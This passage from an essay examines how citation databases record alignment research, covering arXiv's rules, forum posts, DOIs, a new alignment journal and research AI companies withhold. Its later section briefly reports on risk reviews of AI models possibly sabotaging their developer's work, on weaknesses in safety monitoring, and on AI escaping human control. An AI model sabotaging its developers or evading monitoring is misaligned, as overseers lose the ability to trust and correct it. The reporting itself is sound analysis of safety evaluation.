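Miura and Sakata interpret the rise as a real change in attitudes, in which preprints became legitimate to cite. I think that's partly right, but some of the rise may come from better recording. Preference jumped more than tenfold between 2013 and 2014, just after the launch of bioRxiv, a biology server that gave its preprints DOIs early on. It jumped again after Crossref created a special category for preprints in late 2016. Both events also made citations to preprints easier for databases to record. Because OpenAlex drops any reference it can't attach to a record, better recording could look like more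 citing in its data.

Miura and Sakata answer a similar objection by arguing that if preprints had simply become easier to find, arXiv's new DOIs in 2021 and 2022 should have produced another rise, and they didn't. This is weak evidence, because biologists use arXiv much less than bioRxiv. Poor recording is a less likely explanation for the overall shortage of citations, because OpenAlex would have to miss nine in ten of the journals' citations to preprints to turn a true result of 1 into a measured 0.1.

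The figures don't apply to alignment research, where machine-learning researchers routinely cite arXiv. The study also counts only citations from journals, so it leaves out preprints that cite other preprints. But it does distinguish between two causes of a low count, which are that researchers didn't cite the preprint or that the database missed their citations. If a researcher reads a preprint and chooses not to cite it in a journal article, the database has made no mistake. A correction for poor coverage should therefore restore only the citations that people made.

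### Who can post on arXiv

All of this applies only to papers on arXiv, which has tightened its rules four times since October 2025. Each time, it was responding to a growing number of low-quality submissions, many written with AI.

The first change affects only computer science. *Attention Authors* (2025), a post on arXiv's blog, announces that review articles and position papers must pass peer review at a journal or conference before they can be submitted to arXiv. The Decoder, an AI news site, adds that authors must show proof of acceptance and that arXiv will probably reject the paper without it. The library of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology quotes arXiv's explanation that language models have made papers without new research results "fast and easy to write", and that the influx is worst in computer science.

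This rule depends on the type of paper, not the author's employer. In alignment research, it should most hinder people who write arguments, research agendas and surveys, because authors can still post experimental results straight away. Much of the field's conceptual work was already on forums instead of arXiv, and the rule gives its authors one more reason to leave it there. The rule may also be harder on independent authors, who have less practice with peer review, but that is conjecture.

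The second change, from 21 January 2026, affects first-time submitters. An academic email address used to be enough for them to submit, but they now need an endorsement from an existing arXiv author, according to a report by Gault (2026) for the technology site 404 Media. People who have already posted in the same section are exempt.

The January change took an advantage away from newcomers at universities, who had been able to rely on an academic address. Independent researchers never had that advantage. The rules now treat the two groups more equally, but a doctoral student can ask a supervisor for an endorsement, while someone working alone may not know anybody who qualifies. Fellows on programmes such as MATS are in between, since a mentor at an AI company or university can endorse them or submit a joint paper.

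arXiv treats institutional and independent authors less equally in mathematics. According to its *Math Endorsement* page, an author may be endorsed automatically if they have an institutional email address and have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted. An independent mathematician with the same publication record has to find an endorser. This could affect the most formal alignment theory, if it is submitted to a mathematics category.

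In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes telling arXiv that its endorsement requirement puts outsiders at a disadvantage, disclosing a disability and asking for an accommodation. By the researcher's account, arXiv replied that it couldn't make exceptions, without addressing the substance of the complaint. The letter shows that the requirement can be an obstacle, but one case doesn't show how often it stops good research.

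Since May 2026, authors who submit unchecked language-model output to arXiv have risked a one-year suspension. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, says the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence" of such output (CERN Courier, 2026). Examples include references to papers that don't exist and instructions that the model left in the text. The penalty is unlikely to affect any careful author, and it should keep some false references out of the databases.

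arXiv's latest rule, in force since 1 October 2026, caps each person at two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at once. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on arXiv's blog, Boboris (2026) explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how many papers anyone could write, and moderators dealt individually with the few people who far exceeded it. That limit is no longer clear. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as in September 2024, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

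Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, gives fairness as a reason. In a statement that Gault quotes, he says a fairly small proportion of authors submit many poor papers and use up the volunteers' time, so good papers can wait days or weeks.

Growth is especially fast in the subjects closest to alignment. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, says that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold in two years. Gault gives the sixfold figure for all of computer science, but this is hard to reconcile with total submissions only doubling. Both could be true only if computer science supplied less than a fifth of all submissions in 2024, or if other fields shrank.

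According to theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematics network Mathstodon, the cap covers all subjects together and counts rejected submissions, but not joint papers that a co-author submits. New versions of an existing paper have a separate limit. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get around the cap by taking turns to submit.

If so, a lab team with twenty authors could post forty papers a month, while a researcher who always works alone could post two. But two a month is 24 a year, and few people write that many good papers without help. The cap is more likely to hurt a solo author whose submissions arXiv rejects, since two rejections use up the month's allowance. It could also hurt people who use AI to do research quickly. Avasthi argues that they can now get from a question to a result in days, and that arXiv has tied the pace of publication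 to its moderators' time, when it should depend on how much science people are doing.

So far the cap hasn't reduced the total number of submissions. According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October. That is 4% more than in September, but because October is a day longer, the daily average rose by less than 1%. One month is too short to tell whether the cap slowed the growth, especially as authors may still be learning how to share out their submissions.

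None of these figures separate academic, lab and independent authors. To show whom the rules keep out, arXiv would need to publish counts of rejections and failed endorsement requests by type of author, ideally for the months before and after each change. Even those counts would miss people who read the rules and never tried to submit.

An author who can't post on arXiv can still put a PDF on a personal website, where Google Scholar may find it within weeks. But the paper won't have an arXiv DOI, so it can't enter the Web of Science preprint index through arXiv, and OpenAlex is much less likely to have a record of it. Google Scholar could therefore show a respectable citation count for a paper that another database doesn't list.

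## What happens when a paper cites a forum post or a lab web page?

Papers on alignment theory often cite forum posts and preprints side by side. In 2025 Abram Demski wrote a paper on updateless decision theory, a proposal for how rational agents should make choices. Demski credits six earlier works in the abstract. Two of them, by Wei Dai and Andrew Critch, are LessWrong posts, and two others, by Scott Garrabrant alone or with co-authors, are arXiv preprints. A database that indexes preprints but not posts would record two citations for Garrabrant and none for Dai, although Dai proposed the theory Demski's paper is about.

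### Where the reference goes

If an article in an approved journal cites Dai's post, Web of Science and Scopus keep a reference-only entry for the post. An analyst who knows what to look for can find the entry through the cited reference search in Web of Science or the list of secondary documents in Scopus.

These entries contain roughly what the citing authors wrote, so one post can have separate entries under its full title, a shortened title and the name of the website. The databases also leave these entries out of an author's standard citation total, which covers only indexed works. Neither database's main collection includes references from arXiv preprints, where most citations of forum posts probably occur.

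OpenAlex normally doesn't record the reference. For one article, it listed only five of the nine references, and three of the missing four were to publications of the US Department of Education, which, like an AI company, isn't a scholarly publisher. Nobody can recover such citations from OpenAlex alone, because the citing paper's record doesn't show that they existed.

OpenAlex doesn't exclude informal publications on principle. It has a record for the R manual, and a forum post with its own record could collect citations the same way. But most posts have no publisher to supply the metadata for a record.

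Semantic Scholar reads the PDFs of citing papers, so it can keep an unmatched reference as a line of text in the paper's reference list. The citation doesn't count towards anybody's total, but an analyst can still use the text.

If Google Scholar's crawler accepts the web page, the post becomes an ordinary search result with a link. If it doesn't, Google Scholar can create an entry from the references in citing papers alone, which it labels as a citation and shows without a link to the text. Both kinds of entry have citation counts, and the author can add either to a profile. A web-only work therefore has a better chance of a visible citation count in Google Scholar than in the other four databases.

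Even if a database indexes a forum post, it will probably miss the citations the post makes. Forum authors usually cite each other by linking a few words, whereas Google Scholar looks for a formal reference list under its own heading. If one LessWrong post builds on another and links to it, none of the five databases is likely to count that as a citation. Indexing every forum post would therefore recover many missing cited works but far fewer missing citing works. Articles on AI companies' websites lose fewer citations this way, since many of them have proper reference lists.

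### What Google Scholar reads on a web page

The pseudonymous essayist gwern reports getting the site gwern.net into Google Scholar mainly by adding *meta tags*, which are lines in a web page's code that software reads and visitors don't see. The tags give the page's title, author, publication date and address, and one indicates that anybody can read the full text. gwern copied them from the scientist Michael Nielsen's websites, which were already in Google Scholar, and isn't sure which are necessary.

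Most of these tags follow a convention named after Highwire Press, a company that hosts journals. A module for the website software Drupal can produce 14 of them. Several, such as those for volume, issue and page numbers, only make sense for a journal. Others are for the institution behind a technical report and the report's number, and these would suit an AI company's web articles.

Under Google Scholar's guidelines, webmasters should include tags for at least the title, the first author's name and the year of publication. If any of the three is missing, Google Scholar treats the page as though it had no tags. Its software then tries to identify the details from the page's layout, which is easier with a conventional paper than with a forum post.

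In 2022, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that some of its posts were appearing in Google Scholar, often with the wrong titles. A search restricted to the forum's address found only about 48 of its thousands of posts. A search-engine specialist explained that, without tags identifying the titles, Google Scholar was inferring them from the page's code. Another user thought Google had found the posts because academic articles, including the user's own, had cited them. Both could be right, since one explains the wrong titles and the other explains how Google Scholar found the posts.

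One of the forum's developers was willing to add the tags but worried that Google might see this as spam, because most posts weren't academic. Judging from experience, the specialist was more than 90% confident that Google would ignore unsuitable pages. The developer also pointed out that many of the forum's users write under pseudonyms. Google Scholar would list their posts under those names, making them hard to combine with papers the same people publish under their real names.

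Some LessWrong pages now have some of the tags. In late November 2026, the page for *Charbel-Raphaël's Shortform* (2025), a collection of short posts by one user, had tags for the title and author but not the publication date. Under the guidelines, that omission would make the other two useless. This combination may be specific to such collections, and other LessWrong pages appear to have neither the title nor the author tag. If ordinary posts are also missing only the date tag, the developers could add it with one line of code. The tags wouldn't guarantee inclusion, because Google Scholar's guidelines also call for sites that consist mainly of scholarly articles.

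In *Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform*, Yalvacer asks for a button on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum that produces a reference in BibTeX, a format many researchers use for their bibliographies. Yalvacer suspects that policy reports largely ignore research posted on the forums partly because there is no such button, but accepts that most posts about AI aren't fit for these reports.

A button that helps authors cite a post would save them a minute or two, and more uniform references would be easier for databases to match. But the inconvenience seems too small to explain much of the neglect. A lack of indexing is a more convincing explanation, because a citation button doesn't help analysts who never find the post. A former research consultant who prepared evidence summaries for governments and companies says these summaries almost always left out anything that Google Scholar and publication repositories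 didn't index.

### Three works that researchers cite

In August 2020 the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist published a LessWrong post called "interpreting GPT: the logit lens". A language model processes text through a series of layers, then converts the last layer's output into a prediction of the next word. The logit lens applies that conversion to the earlier layers, which shows what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. Interpretability papers often cite the post because it introduced the technique and nostalgebraist never published it as a paper.

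References to nostalgebraist's post "interpreting GPT: the logit lens" are unusually hard to match. The author's name is a single word that isn't a surname, and the title begins in lower case, which some citing authors correct. Some papers may give only the nickname "logit lens". Web of Science and Scopus count citations only from papers they index, and could spread those citations over several reference-only entries. OpenAlex might have a record of the post, because it inherited Microsoft Academic Graph, which included some blog posts from before 2022. If it has no record, it shows no citations for the post.

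A later paper can also receive citations that might otherwise have gone to a forum post. In 2023 Nora Belrose and colleagues published an arXiv preprint on the tuned lens, a refinement of the logit lens, which was introduced in a post. An author who uses either technique might cite only the preprint, because it's more recent and looks more like a normal source. The database hasn't missed a citation in that case, because the author didn't cite the post.

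Anthropic's "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" shows that a web-only work can be much easier to identify. The article, published on the Transformer Circuits website in December 2021, describes the calculations inside very small language models. It has named authors, a formal reference list and a suggested BibTeX entry that gives "Transformer Circuits Thread" as the journal. Many citing authors copy that entry, so their references look alike and software should be able to group them easily.

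The article has no arXiv version and no DOI, so OpenAlex has no publisher's deposit to build a record from. It also appeared only days before Microsoft retired its academic database, so OpenAlex is unlikely to have inherited a record from there.

Some earlier research of the same kind had much better records. In 2020 Chris Olah, one of the article's authors, published work on circuits in image-recognition networks in Distill, which registered DOIs. Distill stopped publishing new articles in 2021. A DOI-based database can record citations to the Distill articles but will probably miss citations to the later one on Anthropic's site, even though it looks very similar and has the same sort of interactive diagrams. A fall in Olah's recorded citations per article between 2020 and 2021 could therefore be due entirely to the change of publisher.

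The third work exists both as a post and as a paper. In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant posted "Goodhart Taxonomy" on LessWrong, which describes four ways a measure can stop being useful once people optimise for it. David Manheim, who had discussed the subject with Garrabrant, pushed to turn the post into a paper, and their "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" appeared on arXiv in 2018. Manheim later reported that the paper received seven citations in its first year and 50 more after that, or about 57 in roughly five years.

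Manheim thinks the paper gave the idea valuable exposure. The count is consistent with that, but we can't tell from it how often people would have cited the post without the paper. Perhaps some of the 57 would have.

### Citations split between a post and a paper

Anything written before the arXiv paper appeared could cite only Garrabrant's post. Once both versions exist, an author may cite the post to credit the origin of the taxonomy, but someone writing for a machine-learning conference may prefer the paper because reviewers are more likely to accept it as a source.

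A database is unlikely to combine these citations. Miura and Sakata's rule for connecting preprints with published versions requires the same first author, but Garrabrant wrote the post alone and Manheim is the paper's first author. The titles wouldn't match either. They have two and five words, so even if "Goodhart" and "Goodhart's" count as the same word, the similarity is 2/7, or 0.29, just below the threshold of 0.3. If a database has no record of the post, it can't combine the citations at all.

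It isn't clear that a database should combine Garrabrant's post with the paper that extended it. Manheim estimates that extending the post took about 100 hours of work, which included covering points of disagreement, drawing diagrams and polishing the text. It seems right for Garrabrant to get full credit when someone cites the post. If the database added those citations to the paper's record, Manheim would get credit for a post he didn't write, and under fractional counting Garrabrant would lose half the credit for each citation.

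Keeping the post and the paper apart has the opposite fault of giving too little credit. An analyst who sees only the arXiv record would credit Garrabrant with half of the paper's 57 citations, or 28.5, and nothing for the earlier post it grew out of. The fairest method would be to keep separate but linked records and add their counts only when measuring the influence of the idea.

Google Scholar leaves some of this work to authors. For example, gwern periodically merges entries that Google Scholar has wrongly treated as different works, and searches for papers that mention gwern.net. Most researchers are probably less careful, so two people with equally influential posts could have quite different citation counts.

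### What it takes to turn a post into a paper

The usual way to get a forum post into the databases is to rewrite it for arXiv. In 2022 a widely discussed LessWrong post argued that more authors should do this, mainly because a paper reaches machine-learning researchers who don't read the forums and is easier for other papers to cite. Early citations might attract more readers and citations. A commenter added that a paper lets people outside the community judge the work without first forming an opinion of LessWrong.

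According to the post, most LessWrong posts didn't belong on arXiv. It suggested that preparing a suitable one could sometimes be as easy as making a PDF, and that submission would then take under an hour. Several authors described their own attempts, and most had found the process harder than that.

| Original work | Effort before conversion | Cost of conversion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant's Goodhart post | Well under 300 hours, plus about 50 hours of discussion | About 100 hours | On arXiv |
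| Issa Rice's post on the case for agent foundations | Probably under 20 hours of writing | 89 hours for Rice, 20 to 60 for Manheim | On arXiv |
| A series of posts modelling risks from AI | 1,000 to 3,000 hours | A few dozen hours of paid editing | On arXiv |
| Neel Nanda's post on grokking | Not stated | About $200 for reformatting | arXiv rejected it twice |
| A series on brain-like AI | Not stated | Paid help with conversion software | arXiv rejected it, now on another server |

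Rice's figure is the most reliable because Rice logged the time. With Manheim's contribution, the conversion took between 109 and 149 hours, or about three or four weeks of full-time work, more than five times as long as Rice spent writing the post. But most of the reading and thinking had happened earlier, as part of a larger project, so this comparison overstates how long the conversion took relative to the research.

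Manheim says much of that time went into additional writing, figures and references, which improved the work. Changing to a more scholarly style and struggling with margins and diagrams also took time but didn't improve it. The records don't show how many hours went to each kind of task.

Nanda tried twice, without success, to put a post analysing grokking on arXiv. In grokking, a neural network memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule behind them. arXiv's moderators rejected the first submission, a PDF printout of the web page, as a blog post. They then rejected a properly typeset version without giving a reason, even though one arXiv moderator had reportedly been impressed by the content. An expanded paper with several co-authors did appear on arXiv in 2023.

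One machine-learning researcher suggested as a rule of thumb that a post probably shouldn't go on arXiv if it took less than 300 hours of work. Two of the accepted papers in the table seem to have taken less than that, even including the conversion, so this isn't arXiv's threshold. But five cases from people who chose to join a discussion can't show how often arXiv rejects converted posts.

Another suggestion was for one person to convert the best posts for everybody, since that person would get faster with practice. Supporters noted that arXiv might be suspicious of an account that submitted other people's papers. arXiv's new monthly cap on submissions makes the idea much less practical, because the authors would have to submit most of the papers themselves.

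### DOIs without arXiv

An author whose work arXiv rejects can use another server. The series on brain-like AI is on OSF, a research-sharing platform whose preprint service provides DOIs. Zenodo, a free repository run by CERN, gives a DOI to almost any uploaded research document, including a PDF of a blog post.

Rogue Scholar, an archive for science blogs that opened in 2023, collects posts from participating blogs and registers a DOI for each one. The author doesn't have to rewrite anything in the style of a paper, so each post takes almost no extra effort. For work that is already finished and readable, this seems much better than spending 100 hours on conversion. But a DOI doesn't mean a post has been peer reviewed, and a sceptical academic may still see it as only a blog post.

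A Zenodo DOI doesn't guarantee a forum post a good record in every database. According to Borrego and Urbano, OpenAlex draws its optional, lower-quality collection partly from DataCite, the agency that registers Zenodo's DOIs. A Zenodo copy of a post could end up in that collection, which an ordinary search doesn't cover.

Registering a DOI also does little to get old citations counted. A 2021 paper that cites a LessWrong address will still cite that address after the post's author registers a DOI in 2026. Software could match the citation to the DOI by title, but a database that has already dropped the reference would need to process the citing paper again. Registering the DOI on the day the post is published would avoid this, if later authors use it.

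If LessWrong registered DOIs for every post, it would create records for a lot of casual writing. It would be more sensible to offer them only for posts that authors nominate, or for those on the Alignment Forum. The site would then have to keep a fixed version of each post with a DOI, because authors can edit a post after somebody cites it.

### The Alignment Journal

The newest route is a journal for work that fits neither a forum nor a machine-learning conference. Its organisers announced the plan in early 2026, arguing that conferences favour measurable improvements in AI systems and lack suitable reviewers for some theory, while forums give thorough expert criticism only to the most popular posts.

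MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, announced on 22 October that anyone could now submit. With submissions open, the journal's homepage listed four papers under review and none published. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three. The homepage invites researchers to nominate themselves as reviewers. The journal pays reviewers, with a bonus for finishing early. It plans to publish each accepted paper with a summary in which a reviewer explains the paper's strengths and weaknesses and who should read it.

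The organisers intend to register a DOI for each article and an ISSN for the journal. These identifiers are the journal's most important feature for citation databases, and should make the articles easy for OpenAlex and Google Scholar to record. Web of Science and Scopus approve journals individually, so they may take much longer to add this one.

The journal won't be much help to authors who can't get their work onto a preprint server. According to *The Alignment Journal: Organization, Personnel, and Scope* (2026), a submission must already be on arXiv, SSRN, ECCC, PhilPapers or PsyArXiv. The journal makes exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server doesn't allow, which should help with some of the surveys and position papers that arXiv now restricts. The series on brain-like AI is on OSF, which isn't one of the listed servers, so it would need to move or get an exception.

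Because of this requirement, most of the journal's papers will already have a record before peer review. Publication in the journal adds a second record, which risks splitting citations between the preprint and the article. The organisers hope fast review will limit this, because authors are more likely to cite the final version if it appears soon after the preprint. They have mentioned an ambition to publish within a month of submission, but don't expect to achieve it at first.

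The scope is also narrow. Submissions should make a claim that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. The editors will normally reject interpretability papers that report findings from a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish, so they would probably reject the logit lens post. They also expect to turn away most governance work, and position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Garrabrant and Manheim's taxonomy looks like a much better fit.

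Philosophy is a harder case for the journal. When a reader asked whether it would consider very speculative work on the foundations of alignment, an organiser replied that this would depend on finding an editor with the right expertise. The organiser also worried that a new journal in a technical field could lose credibility by publishing work in areas with less objective standards, but conceded that a journal would be pointless if it excluded the work that matters. So the journal may do the least for the least formal theory, which already has the poorest records in citation databases.

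### The case against converting

Some researchers think most forum authors are right not to seek peer-reviewed publication. A full-time alignment researcher who had published no peer-reviewed papers on the subject in two years said preparing work for machine-learning conferences could halve the amount of research some people do. The loss could be greater if they chose topics to please reviewers. On this view, the important readers are other specialists, who already use the forums and can follow technical language there.

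The same researcher also works on neuroscience and believes more neuroscientists know these ideas through blog posts and personal contact than would have found them through journals. When the researcher asks authors about their neuroscience papers, some reply that perhaps nobody outside their own circle and the referees has read the paper so closely before. An indexed article can have a good record even if hardly anyone has read it.

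Manheim replies that few people are so active in contacting academics, and that early-career researchers without a PhD especially need work that outsiders can recognise. Some forum authors also overestimate their originality, because no referee has told them that somebody else had the idea first. Manheim accepts that a paper can burden its author more than it benefits them, but argues that publication is a public good and that the burden should be weighed against the benefit to the whole field.

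Both sides could be right about different posts. Converting the 2,138 Alignment Forum posts in the 2022 collection at 100 hours each would have taken one person more than 100 years of working time, and most of that time would have been wasted. Converting the best 5% would have taken five or six years. That is a lot of work for a small field, but not an absurd amount if those posts contain much of the forum's lasting value.

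Converting a post into a paper probably takes less time than it did in 2022. Language models can now do much of the reformatting and can help with references and diagrams. An author still has to check the result, and arXiv's moderators have become more wary of model-written text. But the strongest argument against conversion was always the research time it used up, and that argument gets weaker as the routine work gets faster.

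## How much research stays inside AI companies?

A forum post that no database indexes is still public, so someone could find it and count the works that cite it. Better software can't do the same for *unpublished lab research*, meaning research inside an AI company that outsiders can't read or can read only in part. How much of this research a database can index depends on how far the work got before the company stopped it or cut parts of it.

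### What a database can see

Some projects end before anybody writes them up. According to Saunders in *AI Politics 13*, OpenAI started a study of who uses ChatGPT, broken down by gender, and then dropped it. Citation databases have no record of projects like that, so the gap one leaves in a researcher's list of papers looks the same as a gap left by a year of product work.

Researchers also write documents that only their colleagues can read. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) is adapted from a document that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote for an internal audience about a month before he posted the public version in November 2025. Most internal documents never get a public version. Web of Science and Scopus can keep a reference-only entry for one if a journal article cites it, but researchers rarely cite documents they can't read.

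Internal documents presumably also cite other people's work, so citation databases miss those citations as well as the documents themselves. Some of the missing citations would have gone to academic and independent authors. If an independent researcher's forum post changes how a company trains its models, the only written acknowledgement may be in a memo that the researcher will never see.

Companies show some documents only to reviewers they choose. The main reviewer so far is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is a trial report on whether the company's models might sabotage its work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews. Anthropic released its report together with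 METR's review and an internal one. A database could index all three, but not the evidence behind them. Anyone who learns of an unpublished Anthropic finding through METR will probably cite METR.

Even the reviews may be hard to index. METR's web pages tag the title and date and give "METR Blog" as the journal, but they appear to lack the author tag that Google Scholar also requires.

When a company delays publishing a paper, the paper can still have a normal database record once it appears. The record shows when the paper was published, not when the researchers finished it. If another group publishes the same idea during the delay, later authors may cite that group instead, and the database will record those citations correctly.

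A document with parts removed can also have a normal record in a citation database, and its citation count doesn't show that anything is missing. OpenAI left GPT-4's size, architecture and training data out of its 2023 technical report on the model, giving competition and safety as its reasons, and the report still has thousands of citations. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in redacted form, and the contents list refers to one model only as "Model 2".

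### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In October 2026 METR reviewed the part of that risk report about misalignment, the danger that models act on aims their developers never intended. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

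Someone who read only the public version would therefore have overestimated how good the monitoring was. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, so the warning became public without the examples.

The next assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came about two weeks later and was redacted much more heavily. It covers how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence in a table showing what it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their contents.

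*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares how the public and private versions of the risk report describe this speed-up. Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as large but less than twofold, while its private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

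The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's estimate, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial. But readers didn't learn how uncertain Anthropic was about whether the true value was above or below 2. That uncertainty mattered because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, even though the risk of catastrophe was low.

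Redactions don't always matter this much. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR said that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

### What staff may publish

The Financial Times made Google DeepMind's publication rules public in April 2025. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to the text quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that the company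 blocked some papers altogether.

It's less clear how much this affected alignment research. Researchers said DeepMind had held back work that showed its own models performing poorly or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Both kinds of research could easily count as safety work. But a person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the company didn't block papers on security vulnerabilities, and published them after giving the affected developer time to fix the problem. DeepMind's interpretability team had also published disappointing results on sparse autoencoders only weeks earlier.

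The best-known complaints about OpenAI concern economics. In late 2025, four people told Wired that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, as quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. They said this reluctance had contributed to at least two people leaving the economic research team. One of the two, Tom Cunningham, now works at METR, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

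OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits* describes a memo in which OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems. That aim is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the complaint, since a company can publish research on a problem before it has a solution.

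An earlier complaint came from Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research and worked closer to safety. On leaving the company in October 2024, he said that publishing on every subject that mattered to him had become difficult, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. These complaints don't show that OpenAI has suppressed a particular alignment paper.

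Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress across the industry. Its policy on safety research is more open, but Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has instead begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's.

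### MIRI's decision not to publish

At least one nonprofit has kept alignment research secret too. In November 2018 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced that most of its new results would stay internal unless staff specifically decided to release them. MIRI had no product to protect, but it worried that a better understanding of how minds work could also help people build dangerous AI sooner. It also wanted its researchers to think freely, without checking at every step whether an idea was safe to share, and to spend less time explaining their work to outsiders.

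Under the policy, MIRI staff on the secret projects could not receive citations for that work, however good it was. Scott Garrabrant, whose post on Goodhart's law became an arXiv paper, kept publishing theoretical work, which could still be cited.

In late 2020 MIRI reported that these projects had largely failed to meet its hopes, and it began to move away from them. Their absence from the databases still matters, because a failed approach can be useful to know about. MIRI explained so little of what it had tried that another group could repeat it without realising, and nobody outside MIRI can check its verdict.

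MIRI now mostly tries to persuade the public and governments to halt development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published a popular book on the subject in 2025. MIRI also has a technical governance team, which studies how countries could enforce such a halt and publishes its research.

### The reasons for withholding research

The danger of misuse is the easiest reason to defend for keeping research internal. If a company explains exactly how it detects people trying to build biological weapons, some of those people will learn to avoid detection. But this risk justifies removing only particular details, and delaying publication is often enough when the problem can be fixed. Secrecy also prevents other companies from copying a good safeguard and outsiders from finding its faults.

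Competition explains much more of the reported withholding. One DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that it was now unimaginable for the company to release the "transformer papers", which introduced the design behind today's language models. Most industries withhold ordinary product research for the same reason. Competition is a weaker reason to withhold alignment research, because everybody is safer if a rival's models are well aligned. But the same technique can serve both alignment and product development. Training on human feedback, for example, was a safety research topic before it made chatbots commercially useful.

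It can be hard to tell concern about competition from concern about safety. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's November assessment were aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company would make those redactions whether it wanted to stay ahead or feared an AI race.

Critics argue that withholding research does wider harm. The chief executive of Iris.ai, a European AI startup, warned that DeepMind's rules would stifle innovation, though startups clearly benefit from free research by larger companies. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra raises a more serious objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), arguing that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, so the field needs to debate the evidence openly before auditors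 can have a standard to check against.

METR's experience with an earlier Anthropic report supports her. METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. If a few reviewers can find mistakes like these, more readers would probably find others.

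Companies may withhold research because they fear lawsuits, though they rarely admit it. A study showing that a product harms people could help somebody sue its maker. Keeping the study private offers limited protection, because courts can order companies to hand over documents and employees can leak them. Facebook's internal research on Instagram and teenagers was leaked in 2021, and it probably looked worse because the company had kept it private.

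The last reason is the time it takes to write. Turning a finished post into a paper took some forum authors about 100 hours, and a company may prefer to spend those hours on the next model. This is a sensible reason not to polish every result, but a poor one for keeping a readable internal document private. Hubinger released a public version of his internal document within about a month. Most of the remaining work is deciding what is safe to release, which will take longer at a company with more secrets.

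Strict rules can also lead a company to lose staff. Fortune (2026) reports data from the research firm Zeki showing that DeepMind became worse at attracting and keeping researchers at about the time it tightened its rules. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. But rivals were recruiting hard in the same period, so the timing is weak evidence that the rules were responsible.

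### Attempts to size the hidden part

An estimate of unpublished research has to start with what companies publish. In 2024 Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams surveyed papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They found 80 published between January 2022 and July 2024, or about 31 a year for the three companies together. They warned that companies might still have unpublished work on topics with few papers.

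The newer count by Strauss and colleagues, which runs to March 2025, is much larger. But it also covers universities, a longer period and work on reliability, so the difference doesn't show that publishing increased rapidly. Neither count includes all the forum posts and web articles, which made up about half of DeepMind's entries in Arb Research's 2025 review.

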